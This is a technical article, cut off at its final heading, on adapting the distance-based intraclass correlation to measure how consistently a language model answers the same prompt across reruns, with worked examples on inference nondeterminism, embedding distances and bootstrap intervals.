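# Distance-based intraclass correlation as a measure of how consistently a model answers in free text

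## Reruns, reliability and the intraclass correlation

The intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) compares how much repeated measurements of the same thing differ with how much the things themselves differ. Psychologists and medical researchers use it to check questionnaires, raters and instruments. The ICC requires numerical measurements, but Xu, Reiss and Cribben (2019), in *Generalized reliability based on distances*, derived a version that requires only a distance between any two observations, and they applied it to brain scans. Distances can also be computed between texts, so the distance-based ICC (dbICC) could in principle measure how consistently a language model answers the same question in free text. As of December 2026, no published study appears to have computed it for that purpose.

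A rerun is a further answer to the same prompt, collected from the same model in a fresh conversation with the same settings. For Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" a thousand times to Qwen3-235B, an open model, at a setting that should remove all randomness. The model produced 80 different texts, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All thousand answers were identical for the first 102 tokens (the word fragments in which a model reads and writes). Then 992 of them gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City".

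The answers in that first split differ only in wording, since both phrases are true, but other reruns differ in substance. Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, ran five models ten times each on eight tasks, again with settings meant to be deterministic. Accuracy varied by up to 15% from run to run, so a model must have answered some questions correctly on one run and incorrectly on another.

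Psychologists would call this a test-retest design. Lin (2026), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, lists test-retest consistency as one reliability requirement for language models, along with equivalence across prompts with the same meaning and consistency among items that target the same trait. Reruns test only the first of these. A model can answer consistently across reruns of one prompt and still change its moral judgement when the label "Case 1" becomes "(A)", an effect Lin cites from earlier work.

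Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on AI measurement, treats models as the test-takers in a classical study, because the aim there is to tell models apart. Here there is only one model, so the prompts take the role of test-takers, and each rerun is another measurement of a prompt.

### Why reruns differ

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it computes a score $z_i$ for every token $i$ in its vocabulary, and the software turns the scores into probabilities and draws a token at random:

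$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/\tau}}$$

The number $\tau$ is the temperature. Raising it flattens the probabilities, and lowering it concentrates them on the most likely tokens. At temperature 0 the software always takes the most likely token, which is called greedy decoding. The output should then be deterministic, "at least theoretically", as *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) puts it. Every token depends on the text before it, so a single different draw early on can change the rest of the answer.

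Greedy decoding removes the random draw, but small numerical differences remain. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the result of a long sum depends on the order of the additions. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) measured the effect in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (published at NeurIPS as *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*). They ran four open models with greedy decoding on twelve set-ups, which combined two types of graphics processor (GPU), two GPU counts and three batch sizes (the number of requests processed together). In BF16, a common 16-bit number format, the text of one small reasoning model's answers differed between set-ups on over 90% of the problems in a mathematics benchmark. In the more precise 32-bit format, FP32, it differed on 2.2%. On a set of 30 competition problems, the standard deviation of the model's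 accuracy across the twelve set-ups was about 9 percentage points in BF16, or nearly three problems, and zero in FP32.

Rounding errors this small matter only when two tokens are almost equally likely. In one example from Yuan and colleagues, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in one set-up. In another, it gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%, so the two answers diverged at that word.

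Yuan and colleagues attribute changes in the order of the additions to the scheduling of parallel threads inside the GPU. Thinking Machines Lab disputes this because the same matrix multiplication, repeated a thousand times on the same GPU, gave exactly the same bits every time. It attributes the changes to batch size instead. A provider's server groups requests that arrive together, the size of the group changes with traffic, and the GPU routines add numbers in a different order for different sizes. With routines that keep the order fixed, all thousand Feynman answers were identical, which is strong evidence for this explanation, at least for a single server. These routines were slower, taking 42 seconds instead of 26 in a separate test with a smaller model. The fix also does not carry over from one type of GPU to another. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across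 GPU Architectures* (2026) solves this problem with a method called ReproFuse.

At temperature 0, the spread between reruns reflects near-ties between the model's candidate tokens combined with server traffic. The spread is therefore not a property of the model alone, and reruns sent within the same minute may lack the independence that the statistics below require.

Users cannot choose the temperature for many current models. *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) notes that OpenAI's GPT-5 does not offer the setting. Anthropic rejects any non-default value from Claude Opus 4.7 onward, and adds that temperature 0 "never guaranteed identical outputs" on earlier models. In its *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*, Anthropic also tells developers to omit the setting. Some services accept a seed, a number that fixes the random draws, but Microsoft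 warns that answers can vary even with the same seed, and that longer answers generally vary more. When users cannot change the temperature, a rerun study measures variation at the provider's default settings, which is also the variation that users encounter.

### Cached answers

Evaluation software often stores a model's answers to save money. If a researcher asks for five reruns and the software returns the first answer five times, any index of consistency reaches its maximum, even if new answers would have varied.

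Inspect, the evaluation framework of the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), partly guards against this. According to UK AISI's *Caching* page, the software reuses a stored answer only if the model name, prompt, generation settings, tools and epoch number all match. An epoch is one pass through the prompts, so five epochs in one evaluation give five fresh answers, unless the user sets `per_epoch=False`. Separate runs can still share answers because their epoch numbers match. Stored answers last a week by default, so someone who turns the cache on and runs the same evaluation on Monday and Thursday should expect Monday's answers both times. The opposite error is also possible, because a model name such as "gpt-5.5" may come to refer to a newer version, and the second answer then comes from a different model.

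Providers' own prompt caching is harmless here. It saves the work of processing the input, and the model still generates a new answer.

### The classical coefficient

Classical test theory treats each measurement as a true score plus an error. For rerun $j$ of prompt $i$,

$$X_{ij} = T_i + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

Here $T_i$ is the average score prompt $i$ would get over infinitely many reruns, and $\varepsilon_{ij}$ is the deviation of rerun $j$ from that average. The true scores $T_i$ have variance $\sigma_T^2$ across prompts. The errors $\varepsilon_{ij}$ have mean zero and variance $\sigma_\varepsilon^2$, and they are independent of each other and of the true scores.

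Two reruns of the same prompt share $T_i$ and nothing else, so their covariance is $\sigma_T^2$. Each has total variance $\sigma_T^2 + \sigma_\varepsilon^2$. The correlation between them is therefore

$$\rho = \frac{\sigma_T^2}{\sigma_T^2 + \sigma_\varepsilon^2}$$

The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the share of total variance that comes from real differences between prompts. It is 1 when reruns never differ and 0 when there are no real differences between prompts.

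Suppose a model rates the severity of three software incidents from 0 to 10, twice each. The numbers are invented.

| Prompt | Rerun 1 | Rerun 2 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident A | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Incident B | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Incident C | 8 | 10 | 9 |

With two reruns, the estimated error variance for a prompt is half the squared difference between them, which gives 2, 0 and 2. The average, 1.33, estimates $\sigma_\varepsilon^2$. The three means have a variance of 9, but this overstates $\sigma_T^2$ because each mean contains rerun noise. Averaging two reruns halves the error variance, so the excess is 1.33/2, or 0.67, and the corrected estimate of $\sigma_T^2$ is 8.33. The ICC is 8.33/(8.33 + 1.33), or about 0.86, though three prompts are far too few for a trustworthy figure. Sample estimates can fall below zero when the noise exceeds the spread of the means.

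Published studies report several variants of the coefficient, labelled with two symbols in brackets. ICC(1,1) is the coefficient just computed, for a single measurement, and treats the repeated measurements of a prompt as interchangeable. ICC(3,1) is also for a single measurement, but it assumes a fixed set of raters or occasions and ignores constant shifts between them, so a one-point rise in every score in the second round does not lower the coefficient. ICC(2,k) gives the reliability of the average of $k$ measurements. It treats the raters or occasions as a random sample and counts shifts between them as error. ICC(1,1) is the natural choice for independent reruns because they have no meaningful order. ICC(3,1) makes more sense when the measurements come from particular dates or judges.

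### Agreement, reliability and correctness

If the same model rates three other incidents and returns 4 and 6, then 6 and 6, then 6 and 8, the gaps between reruns are again 2, 0 and 2 points. But the means are 5, 6 and 7, with a variance of only 1, and $\sigma_T^2$ is 0.33 after the correction, so the ICC drops from 0.86 to 0.20.

Agreement, meaning how close repeated answers are on an absolute scale, has not changed. The typical error of a single rating is about 1.15 points (the square root of 1.33) in both sets. Reliability has fallen sharply because it compares that error with the differences between prompts, so the ICC depends on the choice of prompts as well as on the model. A company that sends an alert whenever a rating passes 7 needs agreement, since a two-point error is equally harmful whatever the other incidents look like, while a company deciding which incident to handle first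 needs reliability.

If a model gives the same stock refusal to every prompt, its reruns agree perfectly, but the ICC is undefined. The variance between prompts and the variance between reruns are both zero, so the ICC is zero divided by zero.

The ICC also does not measure correctness. If experts would rate incidents A, B and C at 9, 6 and 3, the model has the order backwards, but its ICC is still 0.86 because the formula does not use the experts' ratings. Stanford AIMS Lab gives the example of a thermometer that always reads two degrees too high, which is reliable but not accurate. Similarly, a model that names the same wrong birthplace on every rerun is consistent, and no index in the ICC family can detect the mistake.

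### From scores to text

The calculation above needs a mean and a variance, and texts have neither. One cannot average "Queens, New York" and "New York City", or subtract a true answer from an observed one to find the error. Xu and colleagues had the same problem with brain networks and motion patterns, and they argue that a signal-plus-noise model typically does not apply to such data.

One way to apply the ordinary ICC to free text is to turn each answer into a number, such as a grade. The ICC then measures the consistency of the grades rather than of the answers themselves. In *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases*, GPT-5 wrote test cases for 43 software requirements three times. For 33 of the requirements, the number of valid test cases was the same in all three runs, but the test cases themselves could differ.

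Another option is to count exact matches, which suits multiple-choice questions, where an answer is a single letter. Atil and colleagues therefore report one match rate for raw output and another for the final answers that software extracts from it. Exact matching is too strict for longer text. In the Feynman experiment, all the answers opened with the same 102 tokens, but no single text made up more than 7.8% of them, so two answers picked at random would match less than 8% of the time.

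Hence the usual substitute, an embedding: a list of numbers, often hundreds or thousands long, that a neural network computes from a text. Developers train these networks so that texts of similar meaning get vectors pointing in similar directions. Cosine similarity then compares two vectors $a$ and $b$ by the angle between them:

$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a \rVert \, \lVert b \rVert}$$

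Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions. It doesn't depend on the vectors' lengths. In two dimensions, (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a dot product of 24 and a length of 5 each, so their cosine is 24/25, or 0.96. If all vectors are first scaled to length 1, the squared straight-line distance between two of them equals $2(1 - \cos(a,b))$, which is 0.08 in this example, so a similarity can be converted into a distance.

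Embeddings allow some arithmetic that raw text doesn't, such as averaging, although the average of two answers' vectors may not be the vector of any text. A cosine similarity of 0.9 between two reruns is hard to interpret on its own. If the model's answers to unrelated prompts also have a cosine similarity of 0.9, the reruns are no more alike than any two texts from that model. The dbICC accounts for this by comparing the mean squared distance between reruns of the same prompt with the mean squared distance between answers to different prompts.

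## The index rewritten in distances

The variance of a score is half the average squared difference between two independent draws of that score. Xu and colleagues used this fact to rewrite the ICC without means or true scores. Take the classical model $X_{ij} = T_i + \varepsilon_{ij}$, and pick one answer to prompt $i$ and one answer to a different prompt $i'$. The difference between their scores is

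$$X_{ij} - X_{i'j'} = (T_i - T_{i'}) + (\varepsilon_{ij} - \varepsilon_{i'j'})$$

The four terms on the right are independent, so their variances add up, and the expected squared difference is $2\sigma_T^2 + 2\sigma_\varepsilon^2$. Two reruns of the same prompt share a true score, which cancels, so their expected squared difference is only $2\sigma_\varepsilon^2$. The first quantity is the between-prompt distance, $\mathrm{MSD}_b$, and the second is the within-prompt distance, $\mathrm{MSD}_w$. Dividing the second by the first gives the share of noise in the total variance, and subtracting that share from 1 gives the ICC:

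$$1 - \frac{\mathrm{MSD}_w}{\mathrm{MSD}_b} = 1 - \frac{2\sigma_\varepsilon^2}{2\sigma_T^2 + 2\sigma_\varepsilon^2} = \frac{\sigma_T^2}{\sigma_T^2 + \sigma_\varepsilon^2} = \rho$$

The severity ratings from the previous section (2 and 4, 6 and 6, 8 and 10) provide a check. The squared differences within incidents are 4, 0 and 4, with a mean of 2.67. The squared differences for the twelve pairs of ratings from different incidents average 19.33. The index is 1 − 2.67/19.33, or 0.86, the same as before. This calculation compares single answers, so it doesn't need the earlier correction for rerun noise in the variance of the means. The two methods agree exactly whenever every prompt has the same number of reruns.

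The new formula contains only differences between pairs of observations. Xu and colleagues therefore replace the difference with a distance $d$, which can be any measure of how dissimilar two observations are:

$$\text{dbICC} = 1 - \frac{E[d(X_{ij}, X_{ij'})^2]}{E[d(X_{ij}, X_{i'j'})^2]}$$

The numerator averages over pairs of different reruns of one prompt, and the denominator over pairs of answers to different prompts. For text, $d$ could be the distance between two embeddings or the number of edits that turn one answer into the other. The index is 1 if reruns of a prompt always give the same answer but answers to different prompts differ. It is 0 if two reruns of the same prompt are, on average, as far apart as answers to two different prompts.

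### Computing the index from a table of distances

Suppose there are $I$ prompts and prompt $i$ has $J_i$ reruns. Xu and colleagues estimate each expectation by the plain average over all the pairs of the relevant kind:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{MSD}}_w = \frac{\sum_i \sum_{j<j'} d(X_{ij}, X_{ij'})^2}{\sum_i J_i(J_i-1)/2}$$

$$\widehat{\mathrm{MSD}}_b = \frac{\sum_{i<i'} \sum_{j,j'} d(X_{ij}, X_{i'j'})^2}{\sum_{i<i'} J_i J_{i'}}$$

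The denominators count the pairs. For example, three prompts, A, B and C, with two reruns each give six answers, which form 15 pairs, 3 within prompts and 12 between them. The table shows invented squared distances.

| | A1 | A2 | B1 | B2 | C1 | C2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | – | **0.1** | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| A2 | | – | 0.7 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| B1 | | | – | **0.2** | 0.7 | 0.7 |
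| B2 | | | | – | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| C1 | | | | | – | **0.3** |
| C2 | | | | | | – |

The bold entries are the within-prompt distances, which average 0.2. The other twelve distances add up to 9.6, so they average 0.8. The index is 1 − 0.2/0.8 = 0.75. An estimate from three prompts is very uncertain, so researchers would normally report a bootstrap interval with it.

In a larger study, nearly all the pairs are between prompts. With 100 prompts and five reruns each, there are 500 answers and 124,750 pairs, of which only 1,000 are within prompts. Comparing every pair takes little computation with embeddings, because the software embeds each answer once and then calculates the distances, but it would take human readers a great deal of time.

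When prompts have different numbers of reruns, averaging over all pairs gives heavily sampled prompts a very large weight. Suppose nine prompts have two reruns each and a tenth has ten. Each of the nine supplies one within-prompt pair, and the tenth supplies 45 of the 54 pairs. If the mean squared distance is 0.1 within each of the nine and 0.5 within the tenth, $\widehat{\mathrm{MSD}}_w$ is 0.43. With all between-prompt squared distances at 0.8, the index is 0.46. If each prompt had equal weight, the within-prompt average would be 0.14 and the index about 0.83.

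Random losses, such as requests that time out, make the weights uneven but don't systematically raise or lower the index. The weighting does more harm when a researcher reruns erratic prompts more often to study them, because those prompts then dominate $\widehat{\mathrm{MSD}}_w$ and lower the index. A prompt with a single answer doesn't contribute to $\widehat{\mathrm{MSD}}_w$ but still counts in $\widehat{\mathrm{MSD}}_b$. The simplest remedy is to collect the same number of reruns for every prompt.

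### Answers as vectors

If each answer is a vector and $d$ is the ordinary straight-line (Euclidean) distance, the dbICC reduces to an older coefficient. The true scores and errors are now vectors too, with covariance matrices $\Sigma_T$ and $\Sigma_\varepsilon$. The squared Euclidean distance is the sum of the squared differences in each coordinate, so the derivation above applies to each coordinate separately and the results add up. The sum of the variances of all coordinates is the trace of the covariance matrix, written $\mathrm{tr}$, which gives

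$$\text{dbICC} = \frac{\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma_T)}{\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma_T + \Sigma_\varepsilon)}$$

Xu and colleagues identify this ratio with $R_T$, a reliability measure from *A Unified Approach to Multi-item Reliability* (Alonso, Laenen and colleagues, 2010). Brain imaging researchers treat each image as one long vector and call the same ratio the image intraclass correlation coefficient (I2C2).

The ratio is also an average of the coordinates' ICCs, weighted by each coordinate's share of the total variance. Suppose vectors have two coordinates, one with a total variance of 9 and an ICC of 0.9, and the other with a total variance of 1 and an ICC of 0.1. The plain average is 0.5, but the dbICC is 0.82. If a few directions carry most of the variance in a set of embeddings, those directions largely determine the index, whether or not they correspond to anything a reader would care about.

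Individual coordinates of an embedding usually have no clear meaning, but this does not affect the index, which depends only on distances. Rotating all the vectors together changes their coordinates but not the distances between them, so the index stays the same.

### When the index is a share of variance

The dbICC can still be read as a share of variance, like the classical ICC, if the distance comes from a Hilbert space. A Hilbert space is a space, possibly with infinitely many dimensions, in which lengths and angles behave as they do in ordinary geometry. The condition is that one can assign every possible answer $x$ a point $\varphi(x)$ in such a space so that

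$$d(x, y)^2 = \lVert \varphi(x) - \varphi(y) \rVert^2$$

Each prompt then has a centre, the average position of its answers over infinitely many reruns, which need not be the position of any actual text. Let $V_w$ be the average squared distance from an answer to its prompt's centre, and $V_b$ the average squared distance from the prompts' centres to the overall centre. For independent reruns, $\mathrm{MSD}_w = 2V_w$ and $\mathrm{MSD}_b = 2V_b + 2V_w$, so the index is $V_b/(V_b + V_w)$, again a share of variance.

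This version needs weaker assumptions than the classical model, which assumes that the errors are independent of the true scores and have the same variance for every prompt. Those assumptions would poorly describe a prompt set that mixes arithmetic questions with requests for short stories, because reruns of the stories will vary far more. In a Hilbert space, the errors only need to average to zero for each prompt, and the reruns need to be independent. $V_w$ is then the spread averaged over prompts. Xu and colleagues make a similar point about covariance matrices, where the errors depend on the true scores because every estimate must be a valid covariance matrix. They prove that the decomposition still holds.

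A distance can satisfy all the usual axioms and still fail the condition. Sejdinovic, Sriperumbudur and colleagues (2012), in *Equivalence of distance-based and RKHS-based statistics in hypothesis testing*, state the exact requirement, which is that the squared distance has "negative type". For any answers $x_1, \dots, x_n$ and any weights $\alpha_1, \dots, \alpha_n$ that sum to zero,

$$\sum_{i}\sum_{j} \alpha_i \alpha_j \, d(x_i, x_j)^2 \le 0$$

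For a finite set of answers, a researcher can check whether a Hilbert space can reproduce the distances by subtracting the row and column means from the matrix of squared distances, adding back the overall mean and multiplying by −1/2. If the resulting matrix has a clearly negative eigenvalue, no Hilbert space can reproduce the distances.

Negative type also guarantees that the population value of the index is never negative. The argument uses the energy distance, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. Let $Z$ and $Z'$ be independent answers to one prompt, and $W$ and $W'$ independent answers to another. With the squared distance as its ingredient, the energy distance between the two prompts is

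$$2E[d(Z,W)^2] - E[d(Z,Z')^2] - E[d(W,W')^2]$$

As Sejdinovic and colleagues explain, negative type makes this quantity zero or positive. Its average over all pairs of prompts is $2(\mathrm{MSD}_b - \mathrm{MSD}_w)$, so $\mathrm{MSD}_b$ cannot be smaller than $\mathrm{MSD}_w$. With a distance of negative type, a small sample can still give a negative estimate, but only through sampling noise.

Without negative type, the index can be negative even with unlimited data. Suppose one prompt asks for a definition and always gets the same sentence. Another asks for the definition and an example, and gets that sentence followed by one of three equally likely one-sentence examples. Let the distance be the number of sentences in one answer but not the other. Answers to the two prompts always differ by one sentence, so $\mathrm{MSD}_b$ is 1. Two reruns of the second prompt give the same example a third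 of the time, at distance 0, and different examples otherwise, at distance 2, so their mean squared distance is 2.67. Averaging this with the first prompt's 0 gives an $\mathrm{MSD}_w$ of 1.33, so the index is −0.33.

This sentence count is a proper distance because it is symmetric and satisfies the triangle inequality (a detour through a third point is never shorter than the direct route). The problem is that its square does not have negative type. If the researcher enters the square root of the count instead, the formula squares it back to the plain count, which does have negative type. $\mathrm{MSD}_w$ then becomes 0.67 and the index 0.33.

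Xu and colleagues do not restrict the dbICC to Hilbert distances. One of their examples uses dynamic time warping, which compares two signatures by stretching and compressing their timelines to find the best match. This distance does not come from a true-score model. With such a distance, a dbICC of 0.75 still means that the mean squared distance within prompts is a quarter of that between prompts, but it should not be read as 75% of the variance.

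### Cosine similarity and the unwanted second square

The same problem arises with cosine similarity, which many researchers turn into a distance by subtracting it from 1. For vectors of length 1, 1 − cosine is already half the squared Euclidean distance, as *Dynamic User-Defined Similarity Searching in Semi-Structured Text Retrieval* (2007) points out.

The dbICC formula squares whatever distance the user supplies, so with 1 − cosine it averages the fourth power of the Euclidean distance, up to a constant. The distance that matches the Euclidean one is $\sqrt{1-\cos(a,b)}$. Xu and colleagues use the analogous $\sqrt{1-r}$ when they compare brain scans by their correlation $r$.

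Suppose every pair of reruns has a cosine of 0.9 and every pair of answers to different prompts has a cosine of 0.5. The choice of distance then changes the index as follows.

| Distance entered | Within prompts | Between prompts | dbICC |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\sqrt{1-\cos}$ | 0.316 | 0.707 | 0.80 |
| Euclidean, $\sqrt{2(1-\cos)}$ | 0.447 | 1.000 | 0.80 |
| Angle in radians | 0.451 | 1.047 | 0.81 |
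| $1-\cos$ | 0.100 | 0.500 | 0.96 |

The extra square can turn a good result into a nearly perfect one, but it can also lower the index. Suppose ten prompts have two reruns each, which are identical for nine prompts and have a cosine of 0 for the tenth. The average cosine within prompts is again 0.9. If all the cosines between prompts are 0.5, the correct distance again gives an index of 0.80. But with 1 − cosine as the distance, the mean squared distance is 0.1 within prompts and 0.25 between them, so the index falls to 0.60. The extra square gives large distances more weight, and here the only large distance is within a prompt. A reader who knows only the average cosines therefore cannot correct a published index that contains this mistake.

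Another problem with 1 − cosine is that it breaks the triangle inequality, as Van Dongen and Enright (2012) prove in *Metric distances derived from cosine similarity and Pearson and Spearman correlations*. For vectors at 0, 30 and 60 degrees, the value is 0.134 for each 30-degree step but 0.5 for the whole 60 degrees, so the route through the middle vector is shorter than the direct one. With the square root, each step is 0.366 and the direct route is 0.707, which satisfies the inequality. *Pearson Distance is not a Distance* (2019) reaches the same conclusion for 1 − correlation and traces the use of the square root back to work by Gower in 1966.

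When the distance is 1 − cosine, the index is no longer a share of variance, because the square of 1 − cosine does not have negative type. Sejdinovic and colleagues note that the square root of any quantity of negative type satisfies the triangle inequality, and 1 − cosine does not satisfy it.

The angle between two vectors satisfies the triangle inequality, but its square does not have negative type. For example, four vectors spaced 90 degrees apart around a circle, with weights of 1, −1, 1 and −1, make the sum in the condition positive. In the table above, the angle still gives almost the same index as the Euclidean distance, because the two are nearly proportional at small angles.

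The correct version has a practical advantage, since the squared distance is just 1 − cosine and one can average it directly. If $\bar c_w$ is the mean cosine over pairs of reruns and $\bar c_b$ the mean over pairs of answers to different prompts,

$$\text{dbICC} = \frac{\bar c_w - \bar c_b}{1 - \bar c_b}$$

Readers can therefore calculate the index from any study that reports both averages, provided that it averages over the same pairs. The similarity between reruns is not enough on its own. If $\bar c_w$ is 0.9, the index could be anything from 0.90, if answers to different prompts have an average cosine of 0, down to 0, if their average cosine is also 0.9.

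### What rescaling changes

Multiplying every distance by the same constant $c$ multiplies both mean squared distances by $c^2$, which cancels, so the index has no units. The factor of 2 in the Euclidean formula therefore makes no difference, and neither does reporting distances as percentages instead of fractions.

Only a constant common to all pairs cancels in this way. Dividing each edit distance by the length of the longer text changes some pairs more than others, so it can change the index. Scaling each embedding to length 1 can also change the index if the original lengths differ. Squaring the distances or taking their square roots changes it too, as the cosine example shows, even though the distances stay in the same order. Distances that only take the values 0 and 1 are an exception, because squaring leaves them unchanged.

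Adding a constant to every squared distance changes the index too. Suppose each answer in the three-prompt example ends with a random reference number, which adds 0.1 to the squared distance between any two answers. The within-prompt average rises from 0.2 to 0.3 and the between-prompt average from 0.8 to 0.9, so the index drops from 0.75 to 0.67. Researchers should remove such text before computing the distances, unless they want to count it as inconsistency.

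Values of the index from two different distances are not comparable, even though the index has no units. *Using short-read 16S rRNA sequencing of multiple variable regions*, a study of bacterial DNA, assessed replicate samples with a closely related index. The index was 0.940 with the Bray-Curtis distance, which uses the abundance of each type of bacteria, and 0.762 with the Jaccard distance, which uses only whether each type is present. The samples were the same, so the difference of almost 0.18 comes entirely from the choice of distance. Two embedding models could similarly give different values for the same answers, so a report of the dbICC should name the distance and give $\mathrm{MSD}_w$ and $\mathrm{MSD}_b$ alongside the ratio.

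### Two related coefficients

The bacterial study used the dICC, which Chen and Zhang (2022) introduced in *dICC* for microbiome research. Scientists in that field often summarise samples by a matrix of distances and want to know how well a laboratory method reproduces the relationships between samples. The dICC takes a distance matrix and a label for each replicate. For reruns of a language model, the labels would identify the prompts.

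When every prompt has the same number of reruns, the dICC is exactly $1 - \widehat{\mathrm{MSD}}_w/\widehat{\mathrm{MSD}}_b$, the same as Xu and colleagues' estimate, the dbICC. With unequal numbers, the two differ. Chen and Zhang's software follows the analysis of variance, the standard method for splitting variation into parts within and between groups. It gives a prompt with $J_i$ reruns a weight of $J_i - 1$ in the within-prompt average, whereas Xu and colleagues weight the prompt by its number of pairs, $J_i(J_i-1)/2$. In the earlier example with one prompt of ten reruns and nine of two, the prompt with ten reruns has half the weight in the dICC and five sixths in the dbICC. The dICC is 0.64 and the dbICC is 0.46. A paper with unequal numbers of reruns should therefore state which estimator it uses.

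*dICC* also contains a large-sample theory for the index. The software uses this theory to calculate a standard error without resampling, but only when the numbers of replicates are equal.

The other coefficient compares two named methods instead of interchangeable reruns. It builds on the concordance correlation coefficient that Lawrence Lin introduced in *A concordance correlation coefficient to evaluate reproducibility* (1989) to measure how closely pairs of readings fall on the 45-degree line, where both readings are equal. If $X$ and $Y$ are the readings of the same sample by the two methods, the coefficient is

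$$\rho_C = 1 - \frac{E[(X-Y)^2]}{E_I[(X-Y)^2]}$$

Here $E_I$ is the expected value if $X$ and $Y$ were independent, as though someone had paired the readings at random. Cui, Peng and colleagues generalised the index to distances between microbiome samples in *Assessing the reproducibility of microbiome measurements based on concordance correlation coefficients* (2021). They studied the Euclidean distance and the Aitchison distance, which compares proportions through the logarithms of their ratios. In *imply* (2024), Meng, Pan and colleagues write out the Euclidean version, which replaces $(X-Y)^2$ with the squared Euclidean distance in both places.

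The formula closely resembles the dbICC, but its denominator contains only distances from one method to the other, while the dbICC's also includes distances between different samples measured by the same method. The two indices therefore differ when one method reads systematically higher. Suppose that true scores have a variance of 9, neither method has any random error, and the second method always reads two points above the first. The squared difference between the methods on the same sample is always 4. For two different samples, the expected squared difference is 22 if the methods differ and 18 if they are the same. The concordance coefficient is 1 − 4/22, or 0.82. The dbICC averages over both kinds of pair, so its denominator is 20 and the index is 1 − 4/20, or 0.80.

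When a model is rerun independently under the same settings, the first and second answers do not differ systematically, so the concordance coefficient and the dbICC have the same population value. The concordance coefficient can reach −1 when one method reverses the readings of the other, but independent reruns cannot produce such a reversal. The concordance coefficient suits comparisons between two fixed conditions, such as the same model served by two providers, or answers collected before and after an update. The dbICC suits reruns whose order carries no information, and it extends unchanged to three or more reruns per prompt.

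## Simulations of the bootstrap interval and its bias correction

A dbICC estimate depends on which prompts were in the study, so it needs a confidence interval. The usual formulas for the ICC assume normally distributed scores, but distances between texts need not follow any known distribution. Xu and colleagues therefore use the bootstrap, which treats the collected data as a stand-in for the population and draws new samples from them. The most obvious version of the bootstrap is biased for this index, so they propose a correction and test it on simulated data, where the true value is known.

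### Resampling whole prompts

For a study with $I$ prompts, the procedure has four steps:

1. Draw $I$ prompts at random with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others not at all.
2. Take all the reruns of each drawn prompt and compute the index from them.
3. Repeat these two steps many times. Xu and colleagues used 1,200 repetitions.
4. Take the 2.5% and 97.5% quantiles of the results as the ends of the 95% interval.

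The procedure needs no new answers, because every resample reuses distances from the original table. It resamples whole prompts, keeping the reruns of each one together. Since those reruns already vary, the spread across resamples reflects both the choice of prompts and the randomness of the answers.

### Prompts compared with themselves

In the table of invented distances between answers to prompts A, B and C, the index was 0.75. Suppose a resample draws A twice and B once. The simple bootstrap treats the two copies of A as different prompts and counts the four distances between them as between-prompt distances. Two of these are distances from an answer to itself, which are zero, and the other two are the distance between A1 and A2, whose square is 0.1. The four squared distances therefore average 0.05, while those between A and B average 0.7. Including the distances between the copies of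 A gives an average squared between-prompt distance of 0.48 and an index of 0.72, compared with 0.70 and 0.81 when they are excluded.

The size of the bias follows from the number of prompts and reruns. Two draws pick the same prompt with probability $1/I$, so on average one block in $I$ is spurious. With $J$ reruns per prompt, such a block contains $J^2$ distances, of which $J$ are zero and the rest are within-prompt distances. The expected between-prompt average in a resample is therefore

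$$\left(1-\frac{1}{I}\right)\mathrm{MSD}_b + \frac{1}{I}\left(1-\frac{1}{J}\right)\mathrm{MSD}_w$$

With 10 prompts, 4 reruns and a true index of 0.5, we can choose units in which $\mathrm{MSD}_b$ is 1 and $\mathrm{MSD}_w$ is 0.5. One between-prompt block in ten is spurious because it compares a prompt with its own copy. These blocks average 0.375, which lowers the between-prompt average to 0.9375. The within-prompt average stays at 0.5 because a copied prompt contributes the same distances as the original. The bootstrap values therefore centre on about 1 − 0.5/0.9375, or 0.47. The centre rises to 0.492 with 40 prompts and 0.495 with 70.

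Xu and colleagues remove this bias by leaving out every block that pairs a prompt with itself. The index is undefined when a resample contains only copies of one prompt, because no between-prompt distances remain, but with 10 prompts this happens about once in a billion resamples.

### Coverage in the simulation

Xu and colleagues simulated each observation as a point in a plane and used Euclidean distance. The subjects' true positions and the measurement errors followed normal distributions. The positions had a variance of 1 in each coordinate, and the errors had a variance of 4, 1 or 0.25, which makes the true dbICC 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8. Each data set had 10, 40 or 70 subjects with four measurements each, and there were 500 data sets for each combination of error variance and number of subjects. The table gives the percentage of 95% intervals that contained the true dbICC.

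| True dbICC | 10 subjects, simple | 10, corrected | 40, simple | 40, corrected | 70, simple | 70, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 86.0 | 90.8 | 91.6 | 93.2 | 92.2 | 92.6 |
| 0.5 | 84.8 | 90.6 | 91.4 | 92.0 | 94.0 | 94.6 |
| 0.8 | 85.2 | 89.6 | 90.6 | 92.6 | 92.8 | 94.2 |

The correction raised coverage in all nine settings, by far the most with 10 subjects. For a true value of 0.5, coverage with 10 subjects rose from 84.8% to 90.6%, so the intervals still missed the true value almost twice as often as the intended 5%. With 70 subjects, coverage rose only from 94.0% to 94.6%. Each percentage is based on 500 data sets and has a standard error of about one point, so coverage is close to the intended 95% with 70 subjects but clearly below it with 10.

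### The bias that remains

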